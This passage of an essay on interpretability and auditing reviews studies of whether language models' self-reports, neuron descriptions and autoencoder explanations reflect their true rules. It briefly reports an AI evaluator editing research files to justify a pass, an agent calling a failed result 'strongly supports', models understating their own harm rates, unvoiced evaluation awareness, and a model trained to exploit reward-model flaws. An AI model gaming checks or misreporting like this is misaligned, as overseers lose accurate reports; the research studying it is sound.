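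In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested familiarity in another way, by altering published formulas in 118 scientific problems, typically by adding terms. They also asked 14 models to recall each original formula from a description of its inputs and output. Eleven of the originals were recalled by all 14 models, and 46 were recalled by none.

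Models recovered the complete altered law in 12% to 13% of cases, whether the original was famous or obscure. If knowing a formula kept them from noticing that it had changed, they should have recovered fewer altered laws when they knew the original. GPT-6 did much better than the average, with 42% overall and 39% on formulas that no model could recall.

Familiarity did give the models a head start. Their answers included at least the published formula 92% of the time when every model knew it, and 61% of the time when none did. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all 14 models recovered the published form and none found the complete altered law. Models missed the changes to obscure formulas about as often, so the changes were probably just hard to find, even though the Beer–Lambert result alone looks like an auditor reporting income. The head start may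 also have hidden some harm from the prior. Huang and colleagues chose physically plausible alterations, so these laws are much less arbitrary than a loan model that looks only at addresses.

### Exploring without a warning

Auditors don't usually get a warning that the model they are auditing is strange. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and let them explore for up to 100 turns. The models had no research task and also got no hint that anything was unusual. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law was different. In one scene, two balls rise into the air when they are close together.

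GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. To count as a discovery, a report had to give the law's conditions and measurable constants, and experiments had to support every claim. Claude Opus 5 described the law correctly in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports had enough experimental support. GPT-6 Astra gave enough support in 97.6% of its reports, but got the whole law right in only 19.0%.

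Some of the failures may come from expecting the world to be normal. In one scene, a red ball starts moving while the explorer is holding a blue one. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed this but continued its planned tests, while GPT-6 Astra dropped its plan, investigated the movement and found the law.

Yang and colleagues then told GPT-6 Astra to look for a law, warned it that the physics might be altered, and gave it a clue for each scene. Its discovery rate rose from 7 of 42 runs (16.7%) to 12 of 42 (28.6%). Because it still failed in the other 30 runs, trust in ordinary physics can't explain most of its failures. Raising the limit to 500 turns didn't help, because the model usually stopped after about 40.

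In the one scene where nothing was altered, the AI judge rejected 36.1% of the models' reports, either for claiming an altered law or for explaining normal behaviour without enough evidence. A prior in favour of ordinary physics should prevent such false alarms. DeepSeek-Flash decided that a grey tile was slippery because a ball had travelled further on it, although the ball was already moving when the model pushed it. None of GPT-6 Astra's reports on this scene were rejected. An auditor that made the same mistake as DeepSeek-Flash might examine a loan model that really does use income and report that it uses address.

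## What models say about their own rules

If the bank's lending model is a language model, an auditor can ask it what rule it follows instead of running experiments. It may well answer that it approves people with good incomes. That could be a true report, but the model learned about lending from the same kinds of text as the auditor, so it could also be giving the answer any well-read person would give about a lender.

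Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people's explanations of their own behaviour have this weakness.

### People explaining their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people explain their own choices by judging what would plausibly have caused them, not by observing the actual causes. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

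In one experiment, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave a pair's position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

This shows only that people can be wrong about themselves. As evidence that they are guessing, Nisbett and Wilson compared their answers with those of outsiders. Women read a long job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how facts like these would affect such ratings. The table gives the correlations.

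| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders knew it just as well (0.98). On the other three ratings, the readers were mostly wrong, and in the same way as the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups drew on the same common beliefs. They proposed counting a report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

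### Objections to the comparison

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants' sense of what the experimenter wanted could explain the data. The correlations in the table are also weaker evidence than they look, because each compares group averages on only five facts. With five points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with almost any true value. Averaging also hides anyone who correctly reported an unusual preference.

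A deeper objection is that a tie between insiders and outsiders doesn't prove the insiders were also guessing, because an insider could observe the true cause of a choice and report it correctly while an outsider guesses the same cause. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) explain that this line of research stalled partly because, as the psychologist Peter White had argued, nobody can assume a simple relationship between introspection and accuracy.

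That is a good objection to Nisbett and Wilson's theory of the mind, but it matters much less to an auditor, who learns little from a model's answer if an outsider could have given the same one, however the model arrived at it.

Johansson and colleagues showed 80 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each. Participants also explained six of their choices. For three of the six, the researchers had secretly swapped the pictures, so participants were explaining a choice they hadn't made. Participants noticed only 27.5% of the swaps. One said "I like big eyes" to explain choosing a face they had just rejected. The researchers compared the wording of 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones and found very few differences.

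The explanations of real choices may still have been true, since people can use similar words for a remembered reason and an invented one. But a listener evidently can't tell them apart by the wording.

More recent evidence suggests that people can describe their own choices more accurately than earlier work implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people how much weight they had given to each feature of the options they chose between. The average correlation between their answers and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. A sample of decision scientists had expected them to do substantially worse. Nisbett and Wilson would presumably have asked how well a stranger could guess the same weights.

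### Preferences that common sense cannot supply

With language models, researchers can get around this problem by planting preferences that no stranger could guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did so with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one five weights drawn at random between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weight on ceiling height is −80, he strongly prefers low ceilings. With x₁ to x₅ as a flat's features, each put on a common scale, he picks the flat with the higher score:

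score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character and never showed them the weights. They then gave the models new pairs of options and inferred from the models' choices which weights they were using. The inferred weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had mostly worked. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each feature.

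The table shows how well the reports correlated with the weights the trained models were using. The reports in the first column come from the original models, before any of this training, so those correlations show how well the weights can be guessed from common sense.

| Model | Original model | Trained on choices | Also trained to report weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
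| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

This is strong evidence that models' reports about themselves are more than plausible guesses, because nothing about Macbeth suggests that he likes low ceilings. But the reports were far from perfect. If both sets of weights followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that the reports got the direction of a preference right about two times in three.

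For the last column, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the correct weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had planted. On these, the training raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging because auditors mostly deal with unplanted preferences. But common sense can help the models guess these characters' preferences, so the result is less conclusive than the one with random weights.

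Older models could not state the rules they had learned. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, trained GPT-3 to sort strings of words by simple rules, such as whether a string contains "lizard". It learned ten of the rules well but couldn't state any of them. Even after further training on correct explanations, it never gave a correct explanation for seven of the ten. GPT-4 stated its rules correctly 72% of the time, but its prompt included labelled examples from which an outsider could also have inferred the rule.

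### Where accurate reports come from

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspect. Training on the choices might instead have taught the models to describe themselves correctly as a side effect.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B and examined the model at two points in its training. At the earlier point, its choices followed the planted weights closely (0.82), but its reports barely matched its choices (0.25). By the later point, the figure for choices had risen to 0.92 and the figure for reports to 0.83, although the training included no reports. An auditor who watched only the choices would have seen little sign of the change in the reports.

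To find out what had changed, the researchers built 32 pairs of models. The models in each pair made similar choices, but only one reported its preferences accurately. The researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, so the accurate models' reports depended partly on the same components as their choices.

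This comes closer than any test of accuracy to showing that a report comes from the rule itself. It can't yet show this for any single model, because the two groups' scores overlap. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer by an unrelated route. They also found that all but the smallest of their models reported their preferences more accurately than chance before any training. They attribute this to common sense guiding both the choices and the reports.

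Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical about introspection in general. They count a report as introspection only if it depends on the model's internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and comes from a representation of those states, not just from the states themselves.

They applied these conditions to two kinds of experiment. In one, models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well or better, so the models hadn't needed to know anything about themselves. In the other, models had to detect whether researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. Models that could detect these insertions often gave the same answer when researchers had only written an obsession into the prompt, which suggests that they were noticing that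 something was odd rather than detecting the insertion itself.

Neither experiment involved stating a decision rule. Singh and colleagues credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input, but still think the models might be reciting stored knowledge about themselves instead of monitoring their decisions. A stored description is useful to an auditor as long as it is true, though it may become outdated if the developer trains the model further.

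### Models with ordinary preferences

Most models that auditors face have no random preferences, so the models' common sense may shape both what they do and what they report.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models from four families choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other qualities. They fitted a simple formula to each model's choices, which then predicted 80.4% of its choices on new pairs. The models also named a quality as the most important to each choice, but it matched the one the formula picked out only 61.0% of the time.

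Some of these mismatches are near-ties. The model and the formula disagreed in 42.0% of cases when two qualities mattered almost equally, and in 11.0% when one clearly dominated. But the formula was usually the better guide to which quality drove the model's choice. In 314 cases of disagreement, hiding the quality the formula picked changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while hiding the one the model named changed it 36.0% of the time.

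Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", meaning that the models act as if they had stable priorities but can only partly state them. When they asked the same models in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each quality was, without making a choice, the highest score matched the formula equally often (61.3%). Having just made the choice apparently gave the models no special insight into it. But all the main qualities were sensible, so the study can't show what a model would report if its choices had depended on something arbitrary.

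Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, came closest to repeating with AI models the comparison Nisbett and Wilson made. They measured how often twelve model set-ups showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict these rates. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the correlation was about as high (0.28) when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", and a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, with models putting their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

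By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, these models showed no self-awareness. The questions were about broad tendencies, though, and a model may know more about a decision it has just made. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by asking 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each answer. Other models then predicted the answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The researchers scored the explanations by the share of the possible improvement they delivered:

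gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so the models' self-explanations contained information that an outsider couldn't supply.

Between 5% and 15% of the models' explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve, so both decisions spared the women. Not taking active measures is a familiar ethical principle, and an auditor could easily have recorded it as the rule.

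### What agreement is worth

The model's answer matches the auditor's existing belief in the income rule, but this agreement may not be evidence for the rule. Suppose that 95 of every 100 lending models use income and five use length of residence, which gives the same starting odds of 19 to 1 as before. A model that always answers "income" will be right in 95% of audits. But it would give that answer under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the auditor's probability should stay at 95%. An auditor who treats the answer as independent evidence with 95% accuracy will instead multiply the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, reach 361 to 1, and feel 99.7% sure. Asking five more models that all answer from the same common sense wouldn't help, because they would also say "income" under either rule.

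Suppose that some of the model's answers depend on its rule and are always correct. The rest are common-sense guesses, which name income 95% of the time and residence 5% of the time, whatever the rule. If half of the answers depend on the rule, a model that uses income answers "income" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975, and a model that uses residence does so with probability 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The answer "income" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favor of the income rule. The table shows how sure the auditor should be of the income rule after each answer.

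| Share of answers that depend on the rule | Model answers "income" | Model answers "residence" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 96% | 76% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 9.5% |

A model's account of its rule is therefore most informative when it contradicts common sense. If half of the answers depend on the rule, an answer of "income" barely changes the auditor's mind, while "residence" makes the two rules about equally likely. For the same reason, an unflattering answer should count for more than a flattering one, given the bias that Blandfort and Pawar found.

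All this assumes that false answers tend to be sensible ones. That assumption would fail for some of the models in *Pando*, whose developers trained them to cite irrelevant fields picked at random. It is also hard to know which row of the table applies. Researchers can estimate the share by planting random preferences, but Atkinson and colleagues got very different results from two stages of the same model's training, so an estimate from one model may not hold for another.

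An auditor can use a model's answer about its own rule without trusting it. If the answer mentions length of residence, the auditor can directly test a rule based on it, which they might otherwise never have considered.

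## Automated descriptions of neurons and features

An auditor with access to a model's internals doesn't have to rely on the model's own account of its rule. But a model can have too many neurons for people to study by hand. GPT-2 XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has about 300,000. Researchers therefore have a second language model describe each neuron in words, a practice called automated interpretability. However, the describing model also has priors about what a neuron might plausibly respond to.

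### How a neuron gets its description

A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for each word or word fragment in a text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, established the standard way of turning these numbers into a description, using GPT-4:

1. Run many texts through the model and keep the ones that activate the neuron most.
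2. Show these texts to a language model and ask what they have in common.
3. Have a language model use the description to predict the neuron's activations on a set of texts.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Researchers later applied the same procedure to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list it has learned. Features are often easier to interpret than neurons because a single neuron can contribute to many unrelated features.

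Suppose a neuron responds only to the words "rent", "landlord" and "deposit". The texts that activate it most are nearly all about housing, so the language model describes it as a housing neuron. This description is natural but wrong, because the neuron responds to "a mineral deposit" and does not respond to "a three-bedroom house with a garden".

The score could easily fail to reflect this mistake. Bills and colleagues scored each description on ten texts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. For the first five, predictions based on the description would correctly include activity, though other housing words in those texts might reveal the mistake. The random texts probably have nothing to do with housing, so predictions of no activity would be correct too. If one text in 200 is about housing but contains none of the three words, five random texts have about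 a 2.5% chance of including one.

This is the problem Klayman and Ha described. When a guess is too broad, only a positive test can refute it. Here, a positive test is a housing text chosen regardless of whether the neuron responds to it, and the scoring procedure hardly ever includes one.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make the same argument in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using an imaginary neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, yet it would get a perfect score unless "2001" happened to appear in the random texts. Šekrst and Geld recount that Bills and colleagues had themselves warned that their score can't distinguish what a neuron responds to from something merely correlated with it.

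### Testing descriptions on new words

To find out how often this happens, Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, which put those descriptions in the top 0.6%. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted the description, and the researchers checked whether the neuron responded to them. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

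On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered 50% of the words that the neurons responded to. A neuron described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" but not "Thursday". One described as responding to reflexive pronouns responded to "themselves" but not "herself".

In these cases GPT-4 described a tidy category, but the neuron's actual pattern was more arbitrary. It isn't clear how much GPT-4's expectations caused this, because a neuron that responds to Wednesday but not Thursday, and also to some unrelated words, may be impossible to describe accurately in one sentence. The scores didn't help identify the better descriptions, since their correlation with accuracy on the new test was −0.1. However, all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow makes a correlation hard to detect.

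Vague wording makes some descriptions hard to refute. More than 30% of the descriptions by Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether a neuron's response to "lasagne" would support or contradict that description.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions suggest. Suppose a neuron is described as representing years. While the model reads "The year after 2023 is", researchers replace the neuron's activation with the one it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron does represent the year, the model should answer 2001.

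The researchers made such swaps on groups of neurons with similar descriptions, in tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen from GPT-4's descriptions changed the model's answers no more than swapping random neurons. Swapping neurons chosen by measuring which ones responded to the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the descriptions were at least partly at fault. But the researchers never found a task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so single neurons may be the wrong thing to describe.

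Both the tested model and the language model that wrote the descriptions are now old. Newer models presumably write better descriptions, but that wouldn't fix a score based on texts that rarely reveal the error.

Later work has examined how the choice of test inputs affects the result. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a chest X-ray model with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that really responds to one hospital's markings. They study methods that choose a label from a fixed list by how well it matches the neuron on a sample of images. If the sample is random, they prove, the chosen label will probably match the neuron almost as well as the best label on the list. When the measure is simple accuracy, the shortfall with N labels and n images is, with 95% confidence, at most:

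2 × √( ln(2N / 0.05) / 2n )

With 1,000 labels and 10,000 images, that is 4.6 percentage points. But if the neuron is active on only 5% of images, a label that never applies to any image will match it 95% of the time. The guarantee also covers only labels on the list and images like those in the sample. "Lung opacity" could still be chosen if nobody had listed "hospital marking", or if every image of an opaque lung came from a hospital that marks its images.

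Yan and colleagues also propose repeating the labelling on 100 resampled sets of images and reporting a set of likely labels instead of one. This would expose a label that depends on a few images that happened to be sampled, but not a wrong label that stays the same across samples.

### Investigator agents and published circuits

Some automated systems now run their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an investigator agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to study circuits, groups of components inside a model that together perform a task. In the best-known example, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads in this circuit detect that John's name appears twice, and others copy Mary's name to the end.

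The researchers chose six published circuit analyses. They gave the agent the list of components in each analysis and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent could see which words a head attended to, translate the head's output into likely next words, and swap activations between prompts. It made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged whether each description matched the published one.

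The agent seemed to do well, but a much simpler set-up, in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered once, did about equally well. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the heads and their functions from memory. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the published work. Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task during its investigation, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, so someone reading the transcripts could easily have missed its prior knowledge of the circuit.

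In another task, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the contents of one box. Claude said it didn't recognise any published work on the circuit for this task, but its guess about the general mechanism was broadly consistent with the published one. Here a plausibility prior gave the right answer. This is a problem for the evaluation because, when the true answer is also the plausible one, an auditor can get it right by guessing instead of investigating.

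Claude did use the evidence, however. Haklay and colleagues gradually replaced the experimental results for the Mary-and-John circuit with shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped substantially. If Claude had only been reciting the paper, the shuffling shouldn't have affected its accuracy. Claude could have withstood smaller amounts of noise because it relied on memory or because a pattern was still visible.

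The published descriptions weren't always right either. Human researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word fragment just before the current one. But in 150 passages of ordinary text, that fragment received the most attention only 42% of the time, so an agent that described the head more accurately would have lost marks.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's behaviour, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human grouping for the boxes task scored 0.17, the agent's averaged −0.13, and random groupings averaged −0.24. Claude could guess roughly how the whole circuit worked but was much worse than the human researchers at sorting its parts. This may be because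 the circuit was the largest of the six, with 64 heads.

An agent can also run the right test and disregard the result. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by an AI agent and ten by people. In one case, the agent was trying to replicate the Mary-and-John finding and tested how much of the model's preference for the right name remained when only the circuit the agent had proposed was working. A complete circuit would keep about 100% of the preference, but this one kept −4.2%, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name on average. The agent still used the words "strongly supports" in its report.

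Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. The test produced useful evidence, but if they are right, the agent interpreted it to fit what it expected, like a loan auditor who sees high earners refused and still reports that high income leads to approval.

In another case, the agent claimed to have found the circuit that handles unanswerable questions, although removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. A human evaluator noted that the justification was insufficient, while the AI evaluator that Bai and colleagues built identified the contradiction. Across all 30 pieces, the AI evaluator found 67 of the 87 problems that people found, and 51 that they missed.

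The AI evaluator agreed with the human evaluators more than 80% of the time when it could run the code, and about 45% of the time on average when it couldn't. The versions that couldn't run the code erred by failing too much of the research. These figures rely on a single human evaluator for each piece of research, always one of the paper's authors. In early runs, the AI evaluator sometimes edited the research files to justify a pass.

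### Natural language autoencoders

An auditor who has descriptions of single neurons must still work out what those descriptions mean together. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use a network to describe a whole set of activations at once.

An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Here the code is English. A copy of the audited model, the verbaliser, reads the activations at one layer and writes a few short paragraphs. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads the paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately. If h is the original list of activations, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average over many texts, the measure of success is:

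share recovered = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A value of 0 is no better than always giving the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even readable, so the two networks could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised it for drifting from its initial style. For these summaries, Claude read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to Claude are deliberately leading and introduce unknown biases.

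The verbaliser therefore first imitates an outsider's plausible guesses, much like those of the people in Nisbett and Wilson's study who had never seen the job application. At that stage, the share recovered is typically 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction then roughly doubles this share, so the final descriptions contain much more information about the activations than the guesses.

The verbaliser's descriptions don't become more truthful about details, though, as the rate of false claims about the text the model was reading stayed about the same throughout training. Most false claims were at least close to the subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring words. On average, deleting a true claim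 harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for judging individual claims.

In their October 2026 critique, Šekrst and Geld give an example of a description with two parts: an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. The second could then be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording didn't make the reconstruction less accurate. Similarly, "this applicant has lived at one address for years and is financially reliable" might identify an activation in the loan model very well, even if the model doesn't represent reliability.

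The deletion experiment tested only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing, so it doesn't answer this objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have other evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones, because its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

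They take this as evidence that the description captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might equally represent the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. That is fair, but in either case an auditor would have learned that the formula matters.

The disagreement matters more for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. On ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld object that artificial wording or the typical format of a test would produce the same pattern. None of the experiments rules out such a superficial explanation, although the more natural one is that the model knows it is being tested.

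The best evidence for the autoencoder comes from an audit of a model with planted behaviour. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. A fictitious Oxford study listed these flaws, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. An investigator agent that could only chat with the model and use the autoencoder found the root cause, whereas sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the fictitious study, which nobody could have guessed from common sense.

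However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its information about the study may have come from its own weights instead of the activations. This doesn't matter much to an auditor, since the information would still have come from the audited model.

In the same experiment, a plausibility prior misled some agents. Agents that could search the data from every stage of the model's training did worse than agents that could search only the texts from the first stage, which included descriptions of the study. The agents with more data apparently assumed that bad behaviour comes from the later stages and mostly searched there.

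Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then checking these by other means. This worked when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, and the researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. Šekrst and Geld's most serious objection is that such checks are hardest to make when auditors most need them, because if a deployed model has a hidden objective, nobody has a record of it to compare with the description.

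Evaluation awareness is also hard to check, because nobody can observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still plan to use the descriptions to look for it in future pre-release audits, but they advise readers to be sceptical of individual factual claims.

### Whether the usual checks catch the error

Premise 4 of the argument that audits often report the wrong rule was that the usual checks don't distinguish a plausible rule from the true one. The simplest check is to ask whether an explanation makes sense, and a plausible explanation passes by definition.

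Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe how judging explanations by their plausibility misled researchers who used heat maps to explain a network's decisions. In a 2018 test, many heat-map methods produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. The maps mostly traced edges in the image, which people also notice, so they looked right whatever the network was doing.

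A more demanding check is simulatability, or how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs. Because experiments with people are expensive, researchers increasingly use language models to make the predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that these simulators can often predict the outputs almost as well without the explanation.

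The explained models sort texts into classes, such as the professions of people in short biographies. The simulators had to predict a model's answers on a set of texts, half of which the model had classified correctly and half incorrectly. A simulator that always gave the correct class would score 0.5. But simulators that were given only the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, they had to predict at least 40% of the model's mistakes. Presumably the same texts were hard for both the simulators and the models to classify.

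Explanations did little to help the simulators predict the model's answers. One method explained the answer "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed academic words that count against it. The simulators' average score was 0.712 with either method. On film reviews, the simulators gave the correct answer nearly every time, whatever the researchers showed them, so they must have mispredicted the model on nearly all of its mistakes.

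One remedy is to replace the class names with labels like "Class_0", so that the simulator has to learn from the examples and explanations. The explanations can still reveal the names, however. Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". It scored higher than every real method they compared it with, even though it contains no information about how the model recognises surgeons.

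Poché and colleagues caution that their results don't show that simulators ignore explanations. Three of the four simulators did slightly better with explanations, most clearly on the harder task of distinguishing emotions such as anger and annoyance. All the simulators were fairly small and answered without extended reasoning, so stronger ones may make better use of the explanations.

The loan model shows how a high score could mislead an auditor. A simulator told only that the model decides on loans will probably base its predictions on income and get 90% of the decisions right. Given the false income rule, it will still get 90%, which makes the explanation look good. The auditor has to subtract the score the simulator gets without the explanation, which leaves no improvement. The true rule would raise the score to 100%.

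Premise 4 is therefore largely true of the quick checks. They would reject a description that made no sense, such as "cooking" for the neuron that responds to "landlord", but they often pass one that is sensible but wrong. The premise is much less true of checks that use discriminating tests or intervene on the model. Some of these also take little work, since Huang and colleagues needed only 20 new words or phrases to test whether a neuron responded to what its description covered. No one can count the errors that every check has missed, and how many of the descriptions that pass are wrong also depends on how often models do the sensible thing.

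## How often the sensible explanation of a model is the right one

Premise 3 of the argument that audits often report the wrong rule was that models often follow implausible rules. Experiments with planted rules can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose how many rules would be odd. Behaviours that nobody planted are better evidence, if experiments have shown what caused them.

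### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

*Would this change your answer?* introduces a system called CHIVE that does this on a large scale, mostly with prompts from real users. It works in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour.
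3. An investigator agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit it collects 30 new answers, and another model uses the question to count how many show the behaviour.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep those that score at least 8 out of 10.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, and in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The agent's other edits had smaller effects:

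| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Removed the rest of the script | 93% |
| Added a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Renamed the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Asked Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Renamed the parameters "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Renamed the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |

Gemma made much the same mistake as the loan auditor by reporting the rule that the names suggest instead of the one the code follows. But someone auditing Gemma could easily have guessed that the names caused the mistake, and this sensible explanation would have been right.

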